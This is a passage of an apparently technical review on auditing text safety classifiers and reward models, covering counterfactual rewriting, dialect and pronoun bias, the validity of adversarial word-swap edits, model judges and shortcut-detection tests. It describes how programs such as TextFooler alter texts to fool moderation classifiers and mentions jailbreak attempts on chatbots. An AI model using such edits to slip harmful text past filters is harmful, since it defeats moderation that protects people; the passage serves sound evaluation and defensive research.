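If the original is a question with typos, it scores 0.55 and its rewrite as a command scores 0.50, so commands appear to *lower* the score by 0.05. The second rewrite, a question without typos, scores 0.45, so the difference between the rewrites is again 0.05. In a sample with equal numbers of commands and questions, the errors of single rewriting would cancel out, because 0.15 and −0.05 average 0.05. Single rewriting is therefore most misleading when nearly all the originals are of one kind, for example when an auditor rewrites a set of standard English prompts in a dialect.

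### How well the correction worked

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on whether a film review starts with a vowel, an attribute that should have no effect. One review that began with "Imagine" was full of typos, and the reward model ArmoRM scored it 0.064. GPT-4o changed the first word to "Picture" and also corrected the typos, which raised the score to 0.096. When it changed the word back to "Imagine", the score was 0.095. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the initial vowel lowers the score by 0.032, but comparing the two rewrites reduces this estimate to 0.001.

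The correction also matters for attributes that people worry about, such as length, since reward models may favor long answers. Reber and colleagues changed the length of answers from a forum where people explain things simply. They print eight randomly chosen examples with ArmoRM's scores, and four started out short. Lengthening those four appears to add an average of 0.029 to the score when the long version is compared with the original, but only 0.004 when it is compared with the version that GPT-4o shortened again. Four answers are a small sample, but the two methods also gave very different estimates on the full dataset.

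The experiment closest to a safety audit used a sentiment classifier and about 9,000 film reviews. Because the classifier was very accurate, Reber and colleagues assumed that a review's length had almost no effect on its score. They then selected reviews so that length and sentiment became increasingly correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. Comparing the average scores of long and short reviews made length look very important, but RATE's estimate stayed close to zero throughout. This is good evidence that the rewrites did not change the sentiment along with the length, though the researchers had not independently measured the true effect of length.

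The RATE paper also tested three published reward models. Comparing averages had exaggerated one model's preference for long answers. Its successor was meant to remove that preference and did, but it also began to penalize complex answers. ArmoRM avoided both problems. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so an auditor could probably afford the method.

### Side effects that do not cancel

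The correction fails if the side effects depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose the attribute is a casual tone, which adds 0.05 to the score, and typos again add 0.10. The rewriter removes typos when it makes a text formal but adds them when it makes a text casual, because casual posts often have them. A casual original with typos scores 0.60, the formal rewrite 0.45 and the new casual version 0.60. Single and double rewriting both estimate the effect of tone as 0.15 instead of 0.05. An auditor who suspected typos could detect this problem by counting them in both rewrites.

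The direction of a rewrite seems to matter in practice. Chang and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B made larger errors when a request went against the usual pairing of attributes, such as harder to read but less formal, than when it followed that pairing (0.535 against 0.404). Direction is also likely to matter for dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models tended to continue text in standard English even when the preceding text was in African American English. A rewriter with that tendency may put a post into standard English smoothly but make quite different errors when putting it back into African American English.

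Side effects can also accumulate. In the command example, suppose each rewrite also makes the request slightly milder, which lowers the score by 0.04. The first rewrite then scores 0.41 and the second, after two rounds of softening, scores 0.42, so the estimate is 0.01 instead of 0.05. A third rewrite, back into a question, would reveal the problem, because it should score about the same as the first rewrite but would score 0.33.

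In an extreme example from Reber and colleagues, GPT-4o made a summary of treatments for anxiety less helpful by reducing it to "There are pills and talking." When it was told to make this more helpful, its output was a request for more details, because the original information was gone. ArmoRM scored the three texts 0.164, 0.047 and 0.040, so in this example the double rewrite makes helpfulness appear to lower the score slightly. RATE suits attributes such as tone or form better than attributes that consist of information. A safety auditor would need to check for rewrites that lose the harmful detail, and for refusals, since Reber and colleagues found safety-trained models reluctant even to make text less helpful.

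Another option is to screen the rewrites. *RewardExplainer* (2026), also about reward models, had two language models grade rewrites from 1 to 10 on how well they changed the target attribute and preserved the rest. It used untargeted edits for comparison. Screening can remove obvious failures, but a grader may miss a small spelling change that affects the classifier's output.

### Pronouns and toxicity labels

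No published work appears to apply RATE to a text safety classifier. The nearest equivalent is an experiment in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) on language models that label comments as toxic. Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news-site comments that people had already rated. Among comments the raters considered non-toxic, the model flagged 12% of those with no second-person words and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

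Comments that address someone might also differ in other ways, such as containing more disagreement. Yue and Vance therefore took clearly non-toxic replies from deep in comment threads and had another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, write two paraphrases of each, one that kept "you" and one that referred to the person in the third person. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the "you" versions and 18.1% of the third-person versions, a difference of 8.6 points. Both paraphrases are in Sonnet's style, so the effect of that style should largely cancel out, as in RATE. Both are also written directly from the original, so softening can't build up over two rounds of rewriting. But the design still depends on Sonnet making the same unintended changes in both versions.

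Yue and Vance could check the paraphrase results because the attribute was simple enough to edit by rule. Replacing only the pronouns lowered the flag rate on these replies from 28.4% to 19.5%, a drop of 8.9 points, which is almost the same as the drop with paraphrases. This check isn't possible for politeness or dialect because no such rule exists for editing them.

The reverse edit had a smaller effect. Changing "they" to "you" in replies that contained no "you" raised the flag rate from 9.8% to 14.6%. The two edits start from different comments, which is why RATE estimates the effect of each separately. Yue and Vance suggest that "you" deep in a thread usually addresses the person being answered, and that the models react to this.

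All seven language models in the study flagged comments with "you" too often, but most conventional toxicity classifiers did this much less often. In earlier work on cleaning up toxic text, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (*Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*, 2024) searched for small edits that would make a classifier accept a comment. One edited comment replaced a swear word with "hell" and "you" with "they". The researchers wanted to make the text harmless, not to measure what the classifier relied on, so they did not need to find out whether the pronoun mattered.

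### Dialect and prompt filters

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested three filters that check prompts for image generators. GPT-5.4 rewrote 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in five dialects of English. NSFW-T, a small open classifier, wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only 8.0% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service hardly ever flagged a harmless prompt in any dialect. It caught 30.0% of the harmful prompts in standard English, but only 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English.

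As a control, Kim, Choi and Kim added random typos to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, measured by a separate model's numerical representations of the texts. Typos hardly changed NSFW-T's false positive rate, so general strangeness does not explain its errors. The evidence against this explanation is weaker for OpenAI's service, where typos matched to Jamaican English lowered detection by 2.8 points, more than half of the 4.6-point drop for the dialect.

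They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate the dialect prompts back into standard English, but only to check that the meaning had survived. A RATE-style estimate would compare the dialect prompts with these back-translations instead of with the originals. OpenAI's service gave the original and the back-translation of a harmful prompt the same verdict 97.8% of the time. If all the mismatches went one way, they would shift the result by 2.2 points, which is large compared with a drop of 3.1 points. The average scores differed very little, so the actual shift is probably smaller. The estimate would still not meet RATE's assumptions, because two different models produced the translations.

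Back-translation also can't reveal anything that one translator adds and the other removes. One harmless prompt described a boy doing a "dynamic jump trick" on a skateboard. In the African American English version he was "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", and NSFW-T's score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. The word "sick" may account for much of that rise, but the translator chose this slang, and it isn't a feature of the dialect's grammar. No native speakers wrote or checked the prompts.

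The same doubt applies to the fix that Kim, Choi and Kim tested. They retrained the model behind NSFW-T on equal shares of standard English and the five dialects, and the gap in false positives disappeared. But GPT-5.4 had written the dialect prompts for both training and testing, so the new filter may have learned to handle only GPT-5.4's version of each dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on African American Language using human-written texts as well as machine translations. The models' accuracy was 4% lower on average than for mainstream English.

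## Keeping edits realistic, and what invalid edits do to error rates

An edit can change a text's correct verdict, as infilling sometimes does. For example, "I will not hurt you" is a realistic edit of "I will hurt you", but it is no longer a threat. An auditor who overlooks the change will count a classifier's correct response as an error. An edit can also keep the correct verdict but produce text that people are unlikely to post, such as "Me will do hurting at you", which is still a threat.

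### Counting every changed verdict as an error

In a hypothetical example, an auditor makes 1,000 edits to texts that a classifier had labeled correctly. Of these edits, 600 leave the correct label unchanged, and the classifier errs on 5% of them. The other 400 change the correct label, and the classifier rightly changes its verdict on 70% of them.

| | Verdict changes | Verdict stays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
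| Correct label stays | 30 (errors) | 570 (correct) | 600 |
| Correct label changes | 280 (correct) | 120 (errors) | 400 |

An auditor who counts all 310 changed verdicts as errors reports an error rate of 31%. The true error rate on the 1,000 texts is 15%, because the classifier is wrong on 150 of them (30 + 120). The error rate on the label-preserving edits alone is 5% (30 of 600).

In general, let v be the share of edits that preserve the label, e the classifier's error rate on those, and c the share of label-changing edits on which it changes its verdict. For a classifier with two possible verdicts,

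Changed verdicts = v × e + (1 − v) × c

True error rate = v × e + (1 − v) × (1 − c)

Counting every changed verdict as an error penalizes a classifier for changing its verdict when the correct label has changed. If this classifier caught 90% of the changed labels instead of 70%, its true error rate would fall from 15% to 7%, but its apparent error rate would rise from 31% to 39%. A classifier that never changed its verdict would have an apparent error rate of 0% while being wrong on 400 of the 1,000 texts.

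The 31% is still a correct flip rate, but it is a mistake to call it an error rate. Testing whether a classifier uses the word "not" requires edits that change the correct label, and a changed verdict is then a good sign.

An auditor who knows v and c could solve the first formula for e, but the result is very sensitive to both values. The correct v of 0.60 gives an e of 5%, while an estimate of 0.65 gives 10%. Checking the labels of the edited texts is safer, and the auditor needs to check some texts from each of the four cells. Checking only the changed verdicts would find the 30 errors among them but miss the other 120.

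Edits that change the label are also overrepresented among those that change the verdict. In the example, they make up 40% of all edits but account for 280 of the 310 changed verdicts, or 90%. Much of the research on validity covers only edits that changed a verdict, so the share of invalid edits it reports is far higher than an auditor would find by making edits without looking at the verdicts.

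### Automatic checks and the edits that get past them

Checking thousands of edits by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers use automatic checks to reject bad ones. Each made-up edit below changes the correct verdict but can pass the check beside it.

| Check | What it tests | Original | Edit that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | How many characters changed | "You should not hurt him" | "You should now hurt him" |
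| Grammar checker | Whether the edit adds grammar errors | "They deserve respect" | "They deserve beatings" |
| Perplexity | How predictable the text is to a language model | "Nobody should burn down the mosque" | "Somebody should burn down the mosque" |
| Embedding similarity | How close the two texts' numerical representations are | "I will hurt you" | "I will not hurt you" |
| Word list | Whether the new word is a listed synonym | "I'm going to film the mayor tomorrow" | "I'm going to shoot the mayor tomorrow" |
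| Judge | Whether a person or model gives both texts the same label | "Women belong in parliament" | "Women belong in the kitchen" |

The usual measure of edit distance, Levenshtein distance, is the fewest character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Auditors often divide it by the length of the text. Changing "not" to "now" in a 23-character text gives a distance of 1, or 4% of the text's length.

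A grammar checker applies hand-written rules to both versions and counts the violations. It can't distinguish a polite sentence from a threat, and it may reject realistic posts because people often break grammar rules.

Perplexity comes from the probabilities that a language model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. For n tokens,

Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If four tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, their product is 0.001 and the perplexity is about 5.6. Less predictable text has a higher perplexity. A limit on perplexity removes gibberish but not fluent hate speech.

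For embedding similarity, a model called an encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, a and b. The check computes the cosine of the angle between them,

Similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

and accepts the edit if the result exceeds a threshold. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, found that a widely used encoder gave "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90. Replacing "good" with "tasty" scored 0.89, so the encoder treated the opposite meaning as slightly closer. They attribute this to training in which the encoder learns to predict words from their surroundings, since opposites occur in the same surroundings.

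Raising the similarity threshold helps, but has a limited effect. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found that people were more likely to accept a word swap when the similarity was higher. But one program they tested required a sentence similarity of at least 0.936, and people judged that only 3% of its swaps kept the meaning. Sentence similarity probably stays high after a bad swap because changing one word has little effect on the representation of a whole passage.

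Thesaurus lists fail when a word has several senses, as with "film" and "shoot". In the same experiment, people rated one thesaurus-based program's word pairs on a scale from 1 to 7, giving them an average of 3.83 when they saw the words alone and 2.70 when they saw them in context. Words that a language model proposed for a gap scored even lower, because a word can fit a sentence and still change its meaning.

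The checks also wrongly reject some edits that resemble real posts. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, give the example of a review containing "chancs" and "takke". A similarity or perplexity threshold may reject it, although real users make such typos and the meaning is clear. They also sorted edited texts into five levels by similarity, grammar or perplexity. The share that people judged valid did not rise consistently with the level on any of these three measures.

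### How failure rates fell when people checked the edits

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined two programs that replace words with near-synonyms to make classifiers fail. The developers of both had reported high success rates and claimed that the edits kept the meaning. Morris and colleagues took 100 successful edits for each combination of program and dataset, and had ten people rate from 1 to 5 whether each edit preserved the original meaning. The raters saw both versions with the differences highlighted.

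TextFooler's edits received an average rating of 3.28, and the other program's received 2.70. Both were below 4, "agree", which Morris and colleagues had set as the minimum for a valid edit. They warn that the wording of the question matters, because people tend to call two passages "similar" if they share most of their words, even when their meanings differ.

They then used people's ratings to choose stricter thresholds for TextFooler, and added a grammar checker. They raised the minimum similarity of swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9 and set the minimum similarity of whole passages to 0.98. The failure rate here is the share of texts for which the program found an edit that changed a BERT classifier's prediction.

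| Dataset | Meaning rating, before | Meaning rating, after | Failure rate, before | Failure rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Some of the remaining failures were real faults. For example, changing "film" to "films" in a review that advises readers to skip the film turned the verdict from negative to positive.

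Invalid edits account for only part of the fall in failure rates. Hauser and colleagues point out that strict thresholds also reject edits that people would accept. Removing the word-similarity threshold alone brought the failure rate back up to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar checker hardly changed it. The old failure rates were therefore far too high, but the new ones are probably too low.

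Herel and colleagues tested classifiers for offensive and hateful tweets and had people check the edits that changed a verdict, so their results are a useful comparison. Five annotators rated how close pairs of texts were in meaning from 1 to 4, and an average of 2.5 or more counted as the same meaning. They rated 100 pairs for each checked figure in the first two rows below. The 2.4% in the last row is based on only 23 pairs because the strict thresholds produced so few apparent failures.

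| Filter on TextFooler's edits | Offensive tweets, before checking | After checking | Hateful tweets, before checking | After checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common encoder, usual threshold | 75.4% | 20.4% | 69.1% | 27.0% |
| Herel and colleagues' encoder | 68.3% | 30.7% | 65.6% | 45.9% |
| Common encoder, strict thresholds | 1.0% | Not reported | 2.6% | 2.4% |

With the usual threshold, people rejected 73% of the apparent failures on offensive tweets and 61% of those on hateful tweets. With the strict thresholds, people rejected few of the 23 pairs, but the program found almost no failures. The new encoder, which learned from labeled data to separate opposites, led to more valid failures than either threshold setting, so the 27.0% figure for hateful tweets was also too low. The program had often stopped at an invalid edit when a valid one would also have changed the verdict. The 45.9%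 figure could be too low for the same reason, and with 100 rated pairs it is uncertain by several points in either direction.

### Keeping the meaning and keeping the label

Hauser and colleagues concluded that between 96% and 99% of successful edits by four programs were invalid. They showed people individual word swaps and then estimated the validity of whole texts. If a share s of swaps is valid, and a text is valid only if all of its swaps are, then

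P(valid text) = Σ p(i) × sⁱ

where p(i) is the share of texts with i swaps. For TextFooler, people rated 24% of the swaps above "somewhat agree" when they saw the context. A text with two such swaps would have a 5.8% chance of being valid, and one with three swaps a 1.4% chance. The formula treats the swaps as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too generous, because people are less likely to accept several changes together.

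Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, seem to contradict this. They surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 original and edited reviews from three sentiment datasets. Nine word-replacement programs made the edits, all of which had changed a classifier's verdict. Each participant first saw five edited texts mixed with five originals, and labeled each as positive or negative without seeing another version of it. Participants gave 71.86% of the edited texts the original label. For texts edited by TextFooler, the figure was 85.9%, close to the 88.78% for unedited texts.

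The difference arises mainly because Hauser and colleagues asked about meaning, while Dyrmishi and colleagues asked about the label. Changing "My idiot neighbor parked here again" to "My idiot cousin parked here again" alters the meaning, but a toxicity classifier should score both the same. Measuring an error rate requires only that the label stay the same or that the auditor know the new one. Measuring reliance on one word also requires the rest of the meaning to stay fixed.

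An edit can also keep the meaning but change the correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore" in the input to a classifier that separates modern from early modern English. In content moderation, replacing a group's ordinary name with a slur keeps the reference to the group but can make a neutral sentence hateful.

People in the survey gave 28% of the edited texts a different label, but they also mislabeled 11% of the originals, so the share of edits that really changed the label is lower than 28%. Suppose people mislabeled edited texts equally often, and that each edited text is clearly positive or negative. If a share v of the edited texts kept their true label, then 0.888v + 0.112(1 − v) = 0.719, which gives v = 0.78, so about 22% of the edits changed the label. Results varied widely between programs, and people gave the original label to only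 55.4% of the edited texts from the two worst ones.

A valid text can still be unrealistic. The participants suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the edited texts, compared with 21.43% of the originals. Grammar checkers would have missed most of these problems. People reported new grammar errors in 40.6% of the edited texts, while a popular checker found errors in 17.7%.

Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022), in *NaturalAdversaries*, tested a new method that gives a language model the words that most influenced a classifier and has it write a new text around them. People judged whether hate speech examples were coherent, well-formed and likely to be written by a human. They rated 67% and 73% of the texts from two versions of the method as natural, compared with 53% of TextFooler's edits and 27% of another program's. The new texts fooled the classifier less often (30% and 21%, against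 69% for TextFooler). They are better for estimating the error rate than for measuring what the classifier relies on, because a newly written text has no original that differs from it in only one feature.

Ratings of naturalness can also mislead in moderation, because people do post clumsy, misspelled and machine-translated abuse, which an annotator may call unnatural.

### Grading edits by size and kind

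Chen and colleagues propose measuring failures at several sizes of edit and giving small edits more weight, since large ones are more likely to be invalid. They call the size the perturbation degree and compute it differently for each kind of edit:

- for heavy typos, the number of changed characters divided by all characters;
- for word changes and light typos (at most one per word), the number of changed words divided by all words;
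- for changes to whole sentences, 1 minus the embedding similarity of the two versions.

Three annotators then checked 50 successful edits of each kind and size. An edit was valid if the text was still understandable and kept both its label and the meaning that determines that label.

| Kind of edit | Valid at degree 0.05 | At 0.1 | At 0.3 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy typos | 96% | 94% | 26% | 6% |
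| Light typos | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Changed word endings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Synonyms | 44% | 32% | 20% | 14% |
| Words a language model proposes | 46% | 44% | 32% | 20% |
| New sentence structure | Not tested | 28% | 6% | 2% |
| Irrelevant sentence added at the end | 98% | 94% | 94% | 82% |

For most kinds of edit, larger edits are clearly less likely to be valid, but the kind of edit matters at least as much as its size. Putting a typo in half the words is far less likely to produce an invalid edit than replacing one word in twenty with a synonym, so no single size limit would work for both.

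Dyrmishi and colleagues found that changing more words did not affect whether people gave a text its original label, but did make the text seem more suspicious and less clear. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding, because they used a stricter standard that also required the meaning to stay the same.

To combine results across edit sizes, Chen and colleagues start with the accuracy on the largest edits, then repeatedly average the running score with the accuracy at the next smaller size. The smallest edits therefore get half of the total weight, the next size a quarter, and so on. These weights are the same for synonyms as for changed word endings, even though the annotators accepted 44% of the synonym edits and all of the word-ending edits at the smallest size. The paper suggests that future work use the human validity scores as weights, which would reduce the influence of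 invalid edits but not remove it. Those weights would also not measure how often people write texts like the edited ones.

### How far model judges can replace people

Checking edits by hand can remove most of a test set. For *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark of edited texts, five annotators labeled each candidate, which was kept only if at least four agreed and the majority label matched the original. This removed around 90% of the candidates from most of the programs that made the edits. Automatic scores are much more lenient. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), an entry in a competition on fooling text classifiers, reports that its edits did far better on automatic measures of meaning than in a manual check, which found that only 11% kept the meaning.

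Language models now do much of this checking, but even a fairly good judge leaves a large distortion in the error rate. Suppose that, in the example of 1,000 edits, a judge accepts 90% of the label-preserving edits and mistakenly accepts 30% of the label-changing ones. It keeps 540 of the first kind and 120 of the second, for a total of 660 texts. If its mistakes are independent of the classifier's, the classifier changes its verdict on 27 of the 540 and 84 of the 120. The auditor then reports 111 errors in 660 texts, or 16.8%, more than three times the correct 5%. If the judge accepted 95% of the label-preserving edits and only 5% of the label-changing ones, the reported rate would still be 7.2%.

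*Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell when an edit has changed a text's label. Five language models tried to change the labels of news items, film reviews and sentence pairs by editing them. Up to 15 judge models and 90 people then labeled the edited texts. Even the best type of judge differed from the people by an average of 22.78 percentage points in the share of labels it found changed. For example, people found that 62% of one model's edited film reviews had a new label, while the same model, acting as judge, found that 86% did.

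Some of the gap is sampling error, since people saw only 45 edits for each combination of model and dataset. The judges were also open models, and newer models now outperform them. The more lasting finding is that the most accurate classifiers were not the best judges. Judges from a different model family than the editor, with no extra training on the dataset, agreed with people most often.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a more favorable result from comparing a model judge with two people on whether 150 edits kept the meaning. The judge agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.680 between the judge and one person, 0.639 between the judge and the other, and 0.634 between the two people. But these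 edits were not of harmful posts, where the correct label often depends on a policy or on coded language.

Harmful text appears to be harder for model judges to assess. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on chatbot replies to harmful requests, collected during various attempts to get around the chatbots' safeguards. On a balanced sample of 2,746 replies, the judges were slightly more accurate than chance. This overstates their weakness on ordinary text, because people labeled only replies that another automatic judge had called harmful. People rated just 1,437 of those 6,642 replies as harmful, so the sample contained many cases that are difficult for automatic judges.

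Using several judges did not solve the problem. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Two of the four judges were guard models, which points to a risk for audits. If an auditor uses one guard model to check the labels of edits meant for testing another, both may miss the same changes. The auditor would then count the tested model's errors as correct classifications.

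An auditor can measure a judge's mistakes before relying on its decisions. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tests judges with two sets of rewrites. One set changes the correct label but keeps the topic and structure, so the judge's decision should change. The other changes only the layout or wording, so the decision should stay the same. The results give estimates of the two acceptance rates in the example above. People still need to check a sample of the rewrites, because the language model that writes them may not make the requested change.

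The judge should also be tested on edits that differ visibly from the original, because approving nearly identical pairs is little evidence that it can recognize when an edit keeps the meaning. *perturber* (2026), a tool for making edits that keep the meaning, had Llama 3.3 70B compare 313 pairs of texts and reported edit distance alongside the model's verdicts. The share of edits that kept the meaning varied with the kind of edit. The judge often treated added context as a change of message, so an auditor who adds conversation turns to a guard model's input would need to check the labels for those edits separately.

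### Worst case, average and expected error in use

Even if every edit is valid, "the error rate on edited texts" can refer to three different quantities. For a text x, let err(z) be 1 if the classifier is wrong about version z and 0 if it is right. All three quantities have the form

Error = average over texts of Σ w(z) × err(z)

where the weights w(z) for each text add up to 1. They differ only in the weights.

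The *average over edits* weights every edit of a text equally. The *worst case* is the share of texts with at least one version that the classifier gets wrong. The *expected error in use* weights each version of a text, including the unedited one, by how often people write it, and weights each text by how common it is.

The first two are far apart in Chen and colleagues' results. They made at least 100 edited versions of each of 1,000 film reviews and gave them to a RoBERTa classifier. With random typos in 5% of the characters, the classifier labeled 90.1% of the versions correctly on average, but it labeled every version correctly for only 35.5% of the reviews. If each version had an independent 9.9% chance of being mislabeled, almost every review would have had at least one mislabeled version, so the errors must have been concentrated in some of the reviews. Accuracy on the original reviews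 was 95.3%, so about half of the average error was there before any edits.

The worst-case error rate depends heavily on how many edits the auditor tries. It is also the most sensitive to invalid edits, because one is enough to count a text as a failure. If 2% of edits change the correct label and the classifier changes its output to match, a text with 100 independent edits has an 87% chance of containing at least one such edit. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found the same problem with mistakes by judges. In one comparison, a method that tried many variations and counted any success looked like the best, but it became the worst after correcting for false alarms. The paper recommends collecting several apparent failures for each request instead of stopping at the first.

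The average depends less on single mistakes, but its equal weights rarely match how often different edits occur in real use. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) describes measures that average accuracy over a range of edit sizes. A plain average gives a text with 40% of its words changed the same weight as one with 5% changed.

Suppose an auditor tests a moderation service on three kinds of edited posts (the figures are invented):

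| Version of the post | Share of test edits | Share of real posts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited standard English | 0% | 90% | 4% |
| Ordinary typos | 25% | 8% | 10% |
| Regional dialect | 25% | 1.9% | 20% |
| Letters replaced with symbols | 50% | 0.1% | 60% |

The service's average error rate over the test edits is 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.50 × 60 = 37.5%. Its expected error rate in use is 0.90 × 4 + 0.08 × 10 + 0.019 × 20 + 0.001 × 60 ≈ 4.8%. If the service got at least one version wrong for 85% of the tested posts, its worst-case error rate would be 85%. All three figures are correct for the same service.

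An auditor who knows how often each kind of version occurs in traffic can calculate an expected error rate by weighting the test results. If a kind makes up a share q of the test and p of the traffic, each of its results gets a weight of p/q. Ordinary typos would get 0.08/0.25 = 0.32 and symbol substitutions 0.001/0.50 = 0.002. Unrealistic edits would get a weight near zero, so they would hardly affect the result. Weighting can't account for kinds that are missing from the test (q = 0), so the auditor has to test examples of them separately. These include unedited posts and any slang or spelling that the editing method never produces.

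The frequencies can also change once people learn what gets past a filter. If symbol substitutions rose from 0.1% to 5% of posts, and unedited posts fell by the same amount, the expected error would increase from 4.8% to 7.6% with no change to the classifier. The worst case is a better guide to what a determined person can achieve, if the test allows about as many attempts as that person would make.

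A low expected error can also hide a high error rate for a small group. In the example, the service gets one in five dialect posts wrong, but these posts add only 0.38 percentage points to the total, so an audit should report their error rate separately.

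## Tests where the classifier's true reliance is known

Explanation methods can give contradictory scores for the same word, and usually nobody knows which score is right. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows how four methods explain a BERT classifier's verdict on one film review. The word "eastwood" gets the highest score in the review from one method, the lowest from two others and a middling score from the fourth. A developer who suspects that the classifier reacts to names can't tell from these scores whether it does.

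Researchers can test methods for measuring reliance by building a classifier whose reliance they already know. They plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the trained classifier uses it, and check whether each method ranks the planted words first.

### Planting a shortcut and confirming its use

Bastings and colleagues copy some texts from a dataset, insert made-up symbols that occur nowhere else in it, and set each copy's label by the symbols alone. The copies make the dataset 20% larger. There are three types of shortcut:

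- *Single token*: "#0" gives the text label 0, and "#1" gives it label 1.
- *Token in context*: "#0" or "#1" sets the label only if a third symbol is also present.
- *Ordered pair*: both symbols are present, and whichever comes first sets the label.

The two-token types imitate shortcuts that classifiers have learned from real data. For example, some film review classifiers rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", in which "3" means little without the rest. For the two-token types, the researchers also add a single symbol to some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that one symbol alone does not predict the label.

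They used two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity, 9% of them toxic. They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes text one word at a time, on each dataset. The classifiers trained with a shortcut correctly labeled at least 99.7% of new texts containing it. Classifiers trained on the original data correctly labeled 50% of the same texts, which is chance, so the classifiers trained with a shortcut must have relied on the symbols.

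Most Wikipedia comments are harmless, so in the toxicity test a "not toxic" symbol may contribute little to a prediction the classifier would have made anyway. Bastings and colleagues therefore also tested texts in which the shortcut always reversed the original label, and got very similar results.

### Which methods found the planted symbols

The main measure is precision, the share of the planted symbols that a method puts at the top of its ranking. If a comment contains two planted symbols and a method ranks them first and ninth, its precision is 0.5. A second measure, rank, is the position of the lowest-ranked planted symbol, which is nine here.

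Three of the four kinds of method use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a token. The simplest scores each token by the size of its gradient. Another multiplies the gradient by the token's numbers, and Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The fourth kind is LIME. The comparison did not include SHAP.

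The table gives precision on the Wikipedia comments for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order. LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each comment.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.37, 0.54, 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 | 1.00, 0.68, 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients, best setting for each model | 0.70, 0.50, 0.47 | 1.00, 0.95, 0.95 |
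| LIME, unknown-word symbol | 1.00, 0.59, 0.78 | 1.00, 0.85, 0.66 |
| LIME, deletion | 0.94, 0.59, 0.58 | 1.00, 0.96, 0.70 |

Gradient size was nearly perfect for BERT and the worst of these methods for the LSTM on all three shortcuts. Other researchers had considered it unsuitable because it shows that a token matters but not which verdict it favors. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient, a small change from taking its overall size, lowered precision on the toxicity data to between 0.41 and 0.46.

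LIME with the unknown-word symbol always found BERT's single token, but this success did not carry over to pairs. For the token in context, its average rank was 77, compared with 2 for gradient size. It typically ranked one of the two symbols near the top and the other far down, so an auditor reading the list would see only half of the rule.

Gradients require access to the model's internals, so an outside auditor would have to use something like LIME, whose precision can depend on its rule for replacing words. With the token-in-context shortcut in short film reviews, LIME's precision for BERT was 0.88 with the unknown-word symbol, 0.62 with the mask token and 0.63 with deletion. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's training on the task had included the unknown-word symbol but not the mask token. This fits the definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026),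 under which an explanation is faithful only if it predicts the effects of edits and the model has trained on text edited in that way. But on the long film reviews all three rules did about equally well for BERT, and on the toxicity data deletion was better for the LSTM.

Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences in precision mean little, but the reversal between BERT and the LSTM is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

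### Scores that follow the verdict

A complementary test adds a word that the classifier has not learned to use and checks whether a method still scores it as important. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, call this kind of failure *explanatory inversion*, meaning that the scores follow the classifier's output instead of showing how it used the input.

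In their text experiment, a sentence is positive if it contains "apple" or "banana". They trained TinyBERT, a small version of BERT, on this task, then inserted "peach" into 95% of the positive test sentences. "Peach" therefore correlates with the classifier's verdict on the test set, even though it played no part in training.

Their inversion score combines two quantities. Faithfulness, F, is the average over texts of

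Σ aⱼ × | f(x) − f(x without word j) | / Σ | aⱼ |

where aⱼ is the method's score for word j. Reliance on outputs, R, is the correlation between changes in a word's score and changes in the classifier's output when someone alters that word. The inversion score is then

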